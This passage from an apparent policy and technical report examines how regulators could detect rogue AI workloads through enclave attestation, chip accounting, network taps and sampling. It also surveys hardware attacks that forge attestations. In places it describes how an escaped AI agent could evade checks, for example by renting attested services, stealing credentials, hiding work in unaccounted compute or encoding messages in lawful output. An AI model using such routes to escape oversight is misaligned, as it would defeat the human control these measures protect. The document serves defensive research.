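Even if zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption were fast, neither would replace the enclave on its own. The machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof has to read the prompt, so users would have no privacy from the company that runs it. Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt, but it also hides the filter's result, because only the user holds the key. The server could blank out a forbidden answer, but it could not detect that it had done so or raise an alarm. Bicakci suggests running the model in an enclave and using cryptography for small calculations around it. The proof of age in Gloria Z's proposal is one such calculation.

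### An approved program with a rogue purpose

Attestation identifies a program, but a rogue AI may not need to change the program. For example, an agent that has escaped its developer could keep its passwords, notes and control software on a cheap server without a GPU, and do its thinking by renting access to an attested service that runs an approved open model. It could ask the model to fix an error in a script, then summarise a web page, then write a polite email to a company that rents out servers. The service would pass every check in the audit, because the agent's goal appears only in its notes, and attestation doesn't measure data that arrives after launch or sits on another machine.

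Bicakci makes the same distinction for AI that helps judge grant applications. Attestation can show an applicant that the agreed model and scoring rules processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

The consequences differ for the three kinds of rogue workload. Attestation works well against a forbidden model if the software accepts only weights on an approved list. Changing even one weight produces a new hash, which is not on the list. A list of banned models would fail because the same small change would get around it. The approved list also stops a stolen model from running on the server, even if the thief has retrained it. But an AI acting on its own can choose an approved model, and the list would probably include popular open ones.

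Filters inside the enclave can block some of what such an agent might ask for, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for an attack. They are also stronger there than elsewhere. Ansari rates output filters as adequate only against unskilled users and deployers (the companies that run the service). A more capable deployer can switch the filter off, and someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in refusals. If the filter is a separate part of the measured program, switching it off changes the hash, and retraining the model leaves the filter intact. Skilled users remain a problem. Of the 20 safeguards Ansari assesses, 13 are adequate against the least capable users and only three against the most capable.

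Publishing the filter makes it easier to evade, since an attacker can try thousands of phrasings on a private copy. The company could show the filter only to the auditor and publish just its hash, as Bicakci proposes for the scoring rules in grant applications. The public would then depend on the auditor's judgement.

The access check is another obstacle, because an agent without a customer's credentials could not use the service. The agent might steal credentials, though, as human attackers already do.

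Ordinary-looking requests would still get through, because a filter that checks one request at a time misses misuse spread over many. In theory, an enclave could solve this by keeping Anthropic's 30 days of history where only the enclave's own filter, and no employee of any company, could read it. But the leading privacy designs avoid keeping any history. *OpenPcc* erases each request's data before the answer leaves the server, and Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh enclave for every session so that no trace of a prompt remains.

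Building a history inside the enclave would also be difficult. The operator stores the encrypted file and could replace it with an older copy that lacks the most recent requests. Each software update would require transferring the history to a program with a different measurement. If an agent divided its requests among several services, each service would have only part of the history.

Another option is to run the agent itself inside the protected environment, as Omega does, so that the measured software checks its actions as well as its text. A policy could forbid an agent to rent servers or create accounts, even if its emails look innocent. This would help when an agent misbehaves after its owner has put it there, but an agent already running on a machine of its own would have no reason to move into such an environment.

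Trask and colleagues hope that enclaves could also contain a model that attacks its surroundings during a test. They speculate that if the model altered its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. A hash taken at launch would not reflect these changes, so this protection would need additional software that keeps measuring while the model runs.

### How soon a regulator could require it

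Ansari's September 2026 study rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but companies would need about two or three years to build it into their products. Ansari thinks the companies' choice of products is holding it back. The study puts a certificate for each answer, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design, in the five-to-ten-year category. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of the 20 and disagreed on two, by one step each.

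The study's evidence about companies dates from 22 May 2026 and is already partly out of date. It finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered attested inference to customers who build on their models. It also states that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. This was overstated for Anthropic, which had published a design with Pattern Labs in 2025, although *OpenPcc* notes that the design came without a working implementation. The statement is no longer true of OpenAI, which is now testing Private Inference.

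Companies outside the sample have gone further. Cohere has included attestation in its service for businesses since September. Ansari left out Microsoft's cloud on the grounds that it mainly repackages OpenAI's models, but Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which model and software versions it has approved. The estimate of two or three years for services that prove they are private now looks cautious.

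A legal requirement to prove that safety rules are in force would take longer. The rules would have to be in the measured program, and auditors would need reproducible builds and access to code that companies regard as a trade secret. Ansari also expects attestation to work only partly against a state that runs its own data centres, because the state might obtain the keys needed to forge attestations.

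A regulator could sensibly start with tenants who serve open models from a single server. The weights are public, so anyone can calculate their hash. Much of the serving software is open source, so an auditor can read and rebuild it without seeing trade secrets. No model developer currently monitors these services, which is another reason to start with them.

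## Accounting for every chip, so that no workload goes undeclared

An attestation covers only one virtual machine, so a server can pass every step of such an audit while a second virtual machine on the same hardware runs a forbidden model. Gloria Z considers this a gaping hole in any plan that relies on attestation alone.

Most proposals for preventing undeclared workloads begin with declarations. A declaration might state that a server ran a particular model on particular data at a particular time, with hashes in place of anything private. The verifier must check that each declaration is accurate, since the operator could name the wrong model or exaggerate how much computing a job took. It must also check that the declared job follows the rules, and that the declarations together cover all the computing that took place, a property called completeness. Without completeness, an operator could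 accurately declare thousands of lawful jobs and hide a rogue workload by leaving it out.

An honest operator usually has a complete list of its workloads, because its own management software starts every virtual machine. An outsider who cannot take the operator's word needs another way to check that the list is complete, and so does an operator that has lost control of its management software. An AI agent inside a company could start a workload and remove it from the list, and METR already considers small rogue deployments of this kind plausible.

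### What a gap of one per cent allows

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. The declarations make every GPU look fully occupied with approved work, but 1% of the capacity goes elsewhere. That is the equivalent of 100 GPUs, and the time they need for 10²⁴ operations is

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its strict limit at 10²⁴ operations. The example assumes the chips run at full speed. At 34% utilisation, the figure Heim and colleagues used for a large training run, the job would take about 11 months. Either way, a verifier who accounts for 99% of the computing could still miss a violation.

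A rogue model that only answers prompts needs far less hardware than one in training. Eight GPUs can hold a trillion-parameter model, and they make up 0.08% of the GPUs in this data centre. At full speed, they would take four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a limit designed for training would not stop them. A 1% gap in the accounting would leave room for 12 eight-GPU servers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND-led report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They warn that smaller deployments could fall within the margin of error of physical sensors and go undetected. They think only features built into the chips, or devices that record traffic between chips, might account for every copy of a model.

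### Attesting the whole machine

One remedy is to extend attestation from a single virtual machine to everything that runs on the hardware. With secure boot, a chip starts only system software that carries an approved signature. If the approved hypervisor logs every virtual machine it starts and refuses undeclared ones, the operator cannot run one in secret. Baker and colleagues propose that the chips also sign a certificate for each workload, with secure boot preventing the operator from deleting certificates or failing to issue them.

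This works only if secure boot is always on. An operator who could switch it off overnight could run undeclared workloads for a few hours and still produce a clean attestation in the morning. Inspectors would therefore have to open a random sample of machines and check for tampering. They would also need a list of all the chips, because valid attestations from 9,900 GPUs look complete to someone who doesn't know about the other 100. Baker and colleagues add that identifying a model's weights when the operator has disguised them is an unsolved software problem.

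### Counting operations

A verifier could also compare the declared work with the number of operations each chip performed. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

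Counters also threaten privacy, so confidential mode turns many of them off. An hourly total would probably reveal much less than a reading every few microseconds, so a chip could in principle sign the total and keep the finer readings hidden. Current chips were not designed to do this for a verifier.

Even a perfect count would leave some uncertainty. During training, chips often repeat calculations because this takes less memory than storing the results, so they perform more operations than the job strictly requires. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an operator could hide illicit work among the extra operations.

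### Testing what is in a GPU's memory

A model has to be in memory to run quickly, so a verifier can look for hidden models by checking what occupies the memory. Monfared and colleagues built a test for this:

1. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that cannot be compressed.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends the GPU a set of new random numbers.
3. The GPU combines these numbers with the stored data in a hash function that has to read the data in an unpredictable order.
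4. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

If the operator has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for another model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. An H100 reads its own memory at roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second, but its link to the host carries only about 64. Reading 40 gigabytes would take about a hundredth of a second from its own memory and more than half a second over the link. Monfared and colleagues tested both placements on real GPUs, issuing challenges at random moments within a two-minute window, and found the delay large enough to measure even over a network.

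The test covers only the memory filled with random data. A declared model needs most of the memory, and a small undeclared model might fit in what remains. The verifier can instead challenge the GPU about the declared model's weights, which shows that the right model is in memory but doesn't rule out another model alongside it.

Timed puzzles can help detect a second job on a chip. On an older T4 GPU, Monfared and colleagues found that puzzles took longer when a small language model ran on the same chip, and longer still with a larger one. But in a working data centre, the declared job would also slow the puzzle, so the verifier would need to know how much delay to expect from it.

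An undeclared GPU could also answer in place of the declared one. The researchers considered identifying the hardware by tiny differences in how chips round numbers, but this can't distinguish two chips of the same model. The researchers describe all their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proof.

### Running declared jobs again

Recomputation tests whether declarations are accurate. The verifier picks declared jobs at random and reruns all or part of each on hardware it trusts. This would catch an operator who claims to serve a large model but actually serves a small one and uses the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues caution that an operator might fabricate records of a training run that never took place, so the verifier needs further tests for forgeries.

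A verifier can learn little about undeclared jobs from recomputation until it adds up the results, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator shows how it used most of its chip-hours, then argues that too few remain for a violation. For the total to be meaningful, the verifier needs an independent measure of how much work the chips did, and electricity use is the obvious candidate.

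Electricity use alone is a poor measure of how much work a chip is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Using measurements on A100 GPUs, it puts the worst case at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The energy per operation also depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. One schedule the researchers constructed hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

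If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepts several other restrictions, the limit falls sharply, to 5.9%. In Gloria Z's data centre, that would still leave the equivalent of 590 GPUs unaccounted for, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days at full speed.

Sensors may be better at recognising unusual work than at measuring its total amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a current probe detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on one GPU. The method relies on comparison with recordings of approved work, and it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts them. The experiment did not include a rogue model answering prompts beside an approved one, which would be much harder to distinguish.

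### Chips that run only approved software

Detection would matter less if chips could not run undeclared work. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a new digital licence at regular intervals. In a version Ansari describes, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to shut down the logic around it. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

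Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put the controls next to the AI chip instead. A separate processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations, record hashes of the data, or block a job that breaks the rules. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Nobody has yet established how much this would slow the chip down.

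Such a rule could work even in a data centre the verifier has never heard of, because the chips there would need licences too. But it would not affect chips already in use unless someone replaced or modified them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry by refusing them. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a small, known set of the operator's own chips issues the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then learn about every licence but could not refuse one.

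Some hardware limits that work against training would not stop a rogue model from answering prompts. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. A rogue model could easily fit inside one group and send its answers over the slow connection.

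### Recording traffic without a chip that both sides trust

Many of these remedies require the verifier to trust the operator's chips or the companies that made them, which a rival state may refuse to do. A draft design from 2026 tries to avoid this. It assumes that each side trusts only its own processors, and that both can inspect simple optical parts such as glass fibres and splitters. The procedure is roughly as follows:

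1. The operator divides its AI servers into units of a few hundred chips. Data can enter or leave a unit only through certain optical fibres.
2. On each fibre, a splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a simple device that the verifier trusts. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of what the tap sends. The operator calculates the same hashes and confirms that the tap is not leaking anything else.
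4. The operator stores the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and lists which job each part belongs to.
5. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a secure evaluation system inside its own facility.
6. The evaluation system hashes the data again. A different hash would show that the operator had changed something.
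7. Computers in the evaluation system rerun the declared job and compare the result with the recorded output. The machine that does the rerun never receives the recorded output, so it cannot simply copy it.
8. Each side checks the comparison on its own equipment. Only a short result leaves the facility, such as whether the sample followed the rules.

The hashes serve as commitments. They reveal nothing useful about the traffic, but once the verifier has them, the operator can no longer rewrite the record. The verifier also doesn't need to decide in advance what to look for. If someone discovers a new kind of misuse, the evaluation system can search old traffic for it with new software, as long as the operator still has the data.

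This approach suits inference better than counting operations does. To be useful to anyone, a hidden model has to receive instructions and send out results. However little computing it uses, those messages have to pass a tap, and they wouldn't match any declared job.

The operator could still evade the taps in several ways. It could send data by radio or along the power cables, so the facility would need shielding and filters. It could also hide messages in the output of a lawful job. If the same prompt can produce slightly different answers each time it is run, the operator could use the choice among them as a code. The evaluation system therefore has to reproduce each job exactly, which requires recording details such as how many requests the server processed together. A training run that stayed inside one unit might produce almost no outside traffic until somebody collected the finished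 model.

Encryption is a more basic difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key. When a tenant runs an enclave, the operator has only ciphertext, so it could store the traffic accurately but not explain it. The tenant would have to keep the keys or the original text and provide them for the evaluation. Private AI services that erase every prompt after answering it could not do this without giving up one of their main protections.

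The design is still a proposal, and how to install it securely is an open question. Its target cost is less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has shown that a complete system can meet that target.

### How many samples are enough

The verifier does not have to check everything. If a fraction f of the records contains evidence of hidden work, and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

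1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for a huge data centre as for a small one.

Smaller violations take more checks to catch. If a rogue model on one server accounted for 0.08% of the records, the verifier would need about 3,700 checks for the same 95% chance of catching it. At 300 checks a day, the verifier would have about a 21% chance of catching the model on any one day and a more than 95% chance of catching it within 13 days. A rogue deployment that has to run for months would therefore be much more likely to be caught than one that needs only an afternoon.

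The formula assumes that hidden work leaves traces in the records the verifier samples, and that each check detects them. Either assumption can fail. The fraction f is a share of records, not chips, so a hidden training run could use 1% of the chips and produce only one record in a million. Three hundred checks would then have a 0.03% chance of finding it. If the hidden workload bypassed the taps, f would be zero and no number of checks would find it. If the software flagged only one in ten of the suspicious records it checked, the chance in the original example would fall from 95% to 26%.

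The same arithmetic applies to innocent errors. If one lawful record in a thousand fails to reproduce because of a hardware fault or a software bug, an audit of 300 records has a 26% chance of raising a false alarm. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later a temporary shutdown of the machines or partial penalties.

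### How soon these methods could work

Two large reports from 2025 concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI computing, but they differ in emphasis. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the more optimistic. It found that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

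Their plan resembles the tap design. Either the chips' own confidential computing features or devices in the network would produce commitments to the data. But the evaluation would take place in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This may be easier to secure than an evaluation system in every facility, though operators would have to send their most sensitive data off-site, at least in encrypted form.

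Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification. One uses features of the AI chips, two use external devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviewees and national intelligence agencies). The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially.

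| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| External devices such as network taps | Possibly several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One FlexHEG design for existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Operation meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari, citing earlier work |
| Rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Within five years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
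| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation, but uncertain reliability | Baker and colleagues |

The estimate of several months for external devices looks optimistic compared with the rest. Several months may be enough to design and deploy a simple device, but a whole system also needs software to interpret the traffic, a secure place to analyse it, and possibly millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error may require a sensor for every AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

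The estimates also refer to different problems. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that rules must cover small data centres, because developers may learn to train large models across many sites. Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale uses. Finding a rogue model on a single server is closer to the harder problem of covering small data centres, but none of the estimates is specifically for that task.

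### Chips and data centres that nobody has declared

A verifier can account for every operation in every known data centre and still miss a data centre it doesn't know about. Gomes described $160 million of smuggled GPUs. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, more than 50 times the capacity diverted in Gloria Z's example.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. A secret data centre can be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips in the relevant class. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory, visit the declared sites to count them, and install cameras to check that none leave. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to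 destruction, and perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world could provide this service for less than $1 million over several years. Someone who extracted the key could defeat the check by placing a computer in the permitted country to answer for a chip somewhere else.

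Satellite images, heat measurements and suppliers' records can reveal some hidden sites, but an operator can build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Keeping the people involved quiet would be harder, since any of them might talk to an inspector. A data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers, and a frontier model has traditionally needed a large staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

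A rogue AI would have far fewer human accomplices, or none, so if it started an undeclared job in an existing data centre, there might be no one to interview. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken these methods in general, and suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations. That would help only if those systems were not part of the violation.

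Chips that people already own are even harder to track. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and Baker and colleagues consider monitoring consumer hardware impractically intrusive. Most proposed accounting systems would therefore not cover a compressed model running on a few gaming computers, even if every large data centre took part.

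## How attacks on the hardware affect secrecy and attestation

Key release, attested safety filters and many ways of accounting for chips depend on processors keeping their signing keys secret. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone who extracts a key this way can sign attestations for programs that never ran. The same equipment can also reveal an enclave's contents.

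Attackers have four main routes. With physical access, they can tap the connection between the processor and its memory chips. They can exploit side channels, such as timing or memory access patterns that depend on the secret data. They can use flaws in the firmware that runs beneath the enclave. Or they can obtain the keys that certify chips, in which case they don't need to attack a machine.

Some of these weaknesses arose because companies used the technology in a setting it was not designed for. Intel introduced SGX on PCs in 2015, largely to protect films and other licensed content from the PC's owner. On a cloud server, an enclave shares caches and other circuits with other people's software, so an attacker can observe more and has more to gain.

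### Tapping the memory connection

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values and match them with known ones without breaking the cipher. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the 2025 attacks. Intel's SGX for PCs avoided the problem by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel gave that up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

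The attacker sees the ciphertext by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a setup built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate was about $170,000. KU Leuven in Belgium reports that its researchers built the device for their Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment for the same team's earlier BadRAM attack cost $10.

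| Attack | Equipment | Protection attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, which a software fix has since blocked |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | A signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory, despite the fixes for BadRAM |
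| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, newer DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

The figures for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post also reports that the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of a blockchain called Secret, and the network then sent them its secret seed.

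TEE.fail worked on fully updated Intel servers. With an extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could sign an attestation report for any program on any computer, and the report would appear to come from a fully trusted machine. They also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the memory bus.

The attackers defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, then passed the checks while running without any protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's design, helps explain why a broken processor can undermine a sound GPU. According to the study, the confidential virtual machine holds all the code and data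 before they go to the GPU, and has full power to configure the GPU.

The chip makers replied that they had not promised to stop these attacks. Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against attackers with physical access, and did not plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. It pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory addresses. That mode would not stop passive eavesdropping. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same newer processors among those affected and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations.

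NVIDIA's stated threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. But physical attacks that use tweezers and second-hand parts are hardly sophisticated. The essay's author knows of no general-purpose enclave that could withstand $10,000 worth of physical attacks.

The makers' position makes sense for a guarded data centre, where few people can open a server. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. They cannot expect a quick fix. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, and in September 2026 Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

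### Attacks that leave the machine closed

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can sometimes learn an enclave's secrets without touching the hardware. In 2026, researchers from UC San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted Intel virtual machine. Their attack, TDXRay, monitors the tokenizer's use of the processor's cache as it cuts text into pieces for the model, because different words leave different patterns. Programmers can often close such leaks by making memory use and timing independent of the data, but they have to do this separately for each program.

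Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) assesses a timing attack on the same Intel technology and concludes that the company's products are not directly affected, because they run at cloud providers that Flashbots trusts not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may be a reasonable business decision, but it relies on trusting the operator, which an enclave is meant to make unnecessary.

Chip makers usually fix firmware flaws with updates, and a verifier can refuse a machine that lacks them. To stop old firmware from posing as new, AMD gives each version its own signing key. The chip begins with a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and hashes it again and again:

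sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware version v receives only a value derived from sᵥ. Nobody can reverse a hash function, so an attacker who takes over version 10 cannot work out the key for version 11.

Anyone with the root seed can calculate the key for every firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors, using only software. They needed full control of the host, which an operator has. They combined a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 with a new one. The new flaw was that AMD had blocked reads of the circuits that store the seed but had not properly blocked writes to them. With the seed, they could forge attestations for any firmware version.

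AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was needed because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That disclosure does little to help a verifier, because the flawed boot code is permanently written into the chip at the factory and a forged report can show whatever firmware version the verifier wants. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the Milan generation. A cautious verifier would have to refuse Milan processors altogether or accept only those whose history it knows.

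*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory and that the Blackwell generation adds this encryption. GPU memory is harder to tap than a server's main memory, because it sits in the same package as the processor and has no slot for an interposer.

Attestation of the encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs is also incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on B300 servers the operator's software still controls the switches that connect the GPUs. A tenant can check that the links are working, but attestation does not yet cover the control software or the routes it sets up.

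### Who gains when an enclave breaks

The same break can help or harm the search for rogue AI, depending on who controls the machine and who needs the evidence.

| Situation | Effect on secrecy | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator, suspect tenant | The operator can expose the tenant, so the enclave is a weaker hiding place | Little harm, if the operator checks each report against its own list of chips |
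| Suspect operator, outside verifier | The operator can read users' prompts and the model's weights | The operator can forge reports, so they no longer prove anything |
| Operator and tenant collude | No change, since they have nothing to hide from each other | Reports are worth only as much as the physical security that outsiders maintain around the machine |

An honest operator would find the memory attacks awkward to use against a suspected rogue AI. Installing an interposer normally means turning off the machine, which erases the memory the operator wants to read, so the operator would have to prepare servers before a suspect rented them. A side channel such as TDXRay is more practical, because the operator's hypervisor is already running beneath the tenant. But a careful tenant could rewrite its tokenizer to block the attack. The operator would also be attacking its own customer, and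 would presumably want a court order first.

A rogue AI could not physically install an interposer, but it could use a signing key that someone else had extracted. Such a key is a short piece of data that people can copy or sell. Anyone who had it could impersonate an approved enclave and request the decryption key for a developer's model weights. A key server that checked only the measurement and the certificates would release the decryption key. Developers can prevent this by releasing keys only to specific processors they know are in secure locations.

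A list of approved processors helps much less when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has physical access to every processor on it. Suppose a treaty requires every server in Gloria Z's example data centre of 10,000 GPUs to attest to everything it runs. The operator would have to forge reports for about 12 eight-GPU servers to hide work on 1% of the capacity. At WireTap's rate of 45 minutes per machine, one team could extract their keys in nine hours. WireTap worked on older hardware, so a newer server might take longer, but a state would have months. The forged reports would carry valid signatures, so the verifier's software would accept them.

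A customer whose model or data is hosted by a suspect operator has a reason to look for signs of tampering, but if the two collude, nobody inside does. An AI company that owns its data centres is both operator and customer, as is a state that trains models in its own facilities. Outsiders can rely on their attestations only if someone independent controls who opens the machines.

### The chip maker's signing key

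Even an unbreakable enclave depends on the root key of the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Gloria Z considers this dependence the hardest part of the technology to accept. Anyone who has a chip's attestation key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for any program without owning the chip. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either that key or the secret from which the chip derives it.

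If somebody steals one chip's key, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate once it finds out. A stolen root key would be far worse, because the thief could certify any number of nonexistent chips, and revoking the root would also invalidate every legitimate machine that relies on it.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, Chinese inspectors who relied on attestation would have to trust that the US government had never obtained a root key through a court order, a spy or a quiet request. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Either side could refuse to rely on attestation without evidence that a key had been compromised, because the other side could not prove that the keys were safe.

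Inspection gives only limited assurance that the hardware is secure. The security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. The basic procedures worked as expected, but outsiders could not check some of the firmware behind those procedures. The silicon is even harder to inspect. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can weaken a chip without adding circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

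### Proving who guards the machine

Because the memory attacks require physical access, one remedy is to prove who has that access. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from a server at home, the processor maker's certificate links that key to a different processor, so the comparison fails. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

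Intel has a similar scheme and already ships software for it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a common format for the certificates. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one early. If the owner sold a server after one year, its certificate could stay valid for four more, so the draft recommends shorter periods.

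Ownership certificates help only if the owner is honest, since a suspect operator would certify its own machines. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organisations keep a shared register of where each processor is, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. The evidence for adding one can include a visit by members or a radio tag that reveals tampering. Sakurai considers this costly compared with a simple certificate, but a verifier who suspects the operator needs something like it.

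Guards, cameras and locked cages remain the most direct protection against physical attacks. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple also takes X-ray and optical images of the circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and later examines a sample of the servers in use. Apple prevents an attacker from directing a chosen user's requests to a compromised server. Both measures reassure a user who trusts Apple, but a government that suspected Apple would want to take the images itself.

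Some older security devices responded to tampering automatically. The IBM 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, was a small secure computer for banks and similar customers. It erased its keys if somebody opened, drilled or overheated the case. Proposals such as FlexHEG would give AI chips a similar enclosure, but it would have to surround far larger and hotter hardware, and nobody has yet built one for a large AI system.

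### Open designs and other sources of trust

An open chip design lets outsiders check it for deliberate or accidental flaws. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that guards its keys and checks its firmware. Gloria Z, who became more optimistic about open designs after seeing companies support them, reports that some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also favours open hardware but doesn't expect it soon.

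Even with a fully open root of trust, the design of the rest of the processor would usually remain secret, including the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited. A published design is also no proof that the factory followed it. Gloria Z acknowledges that fabrication and supply chains are still opaque, and hopes that demand will open them up one layer at a time.

Physically unclonable functions would let each chip derive its own key from the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in the speed of its circuits. The maker then wouldn't have to install a key and keep a copy. Somebody would still have to record which key belongs to which chip, and a dishonest registrar could add false entries. The method also doesn't protect a key after the chip has derived it, so an interposer could still reveal the key if the processor used it in memory with deterministic encryption.

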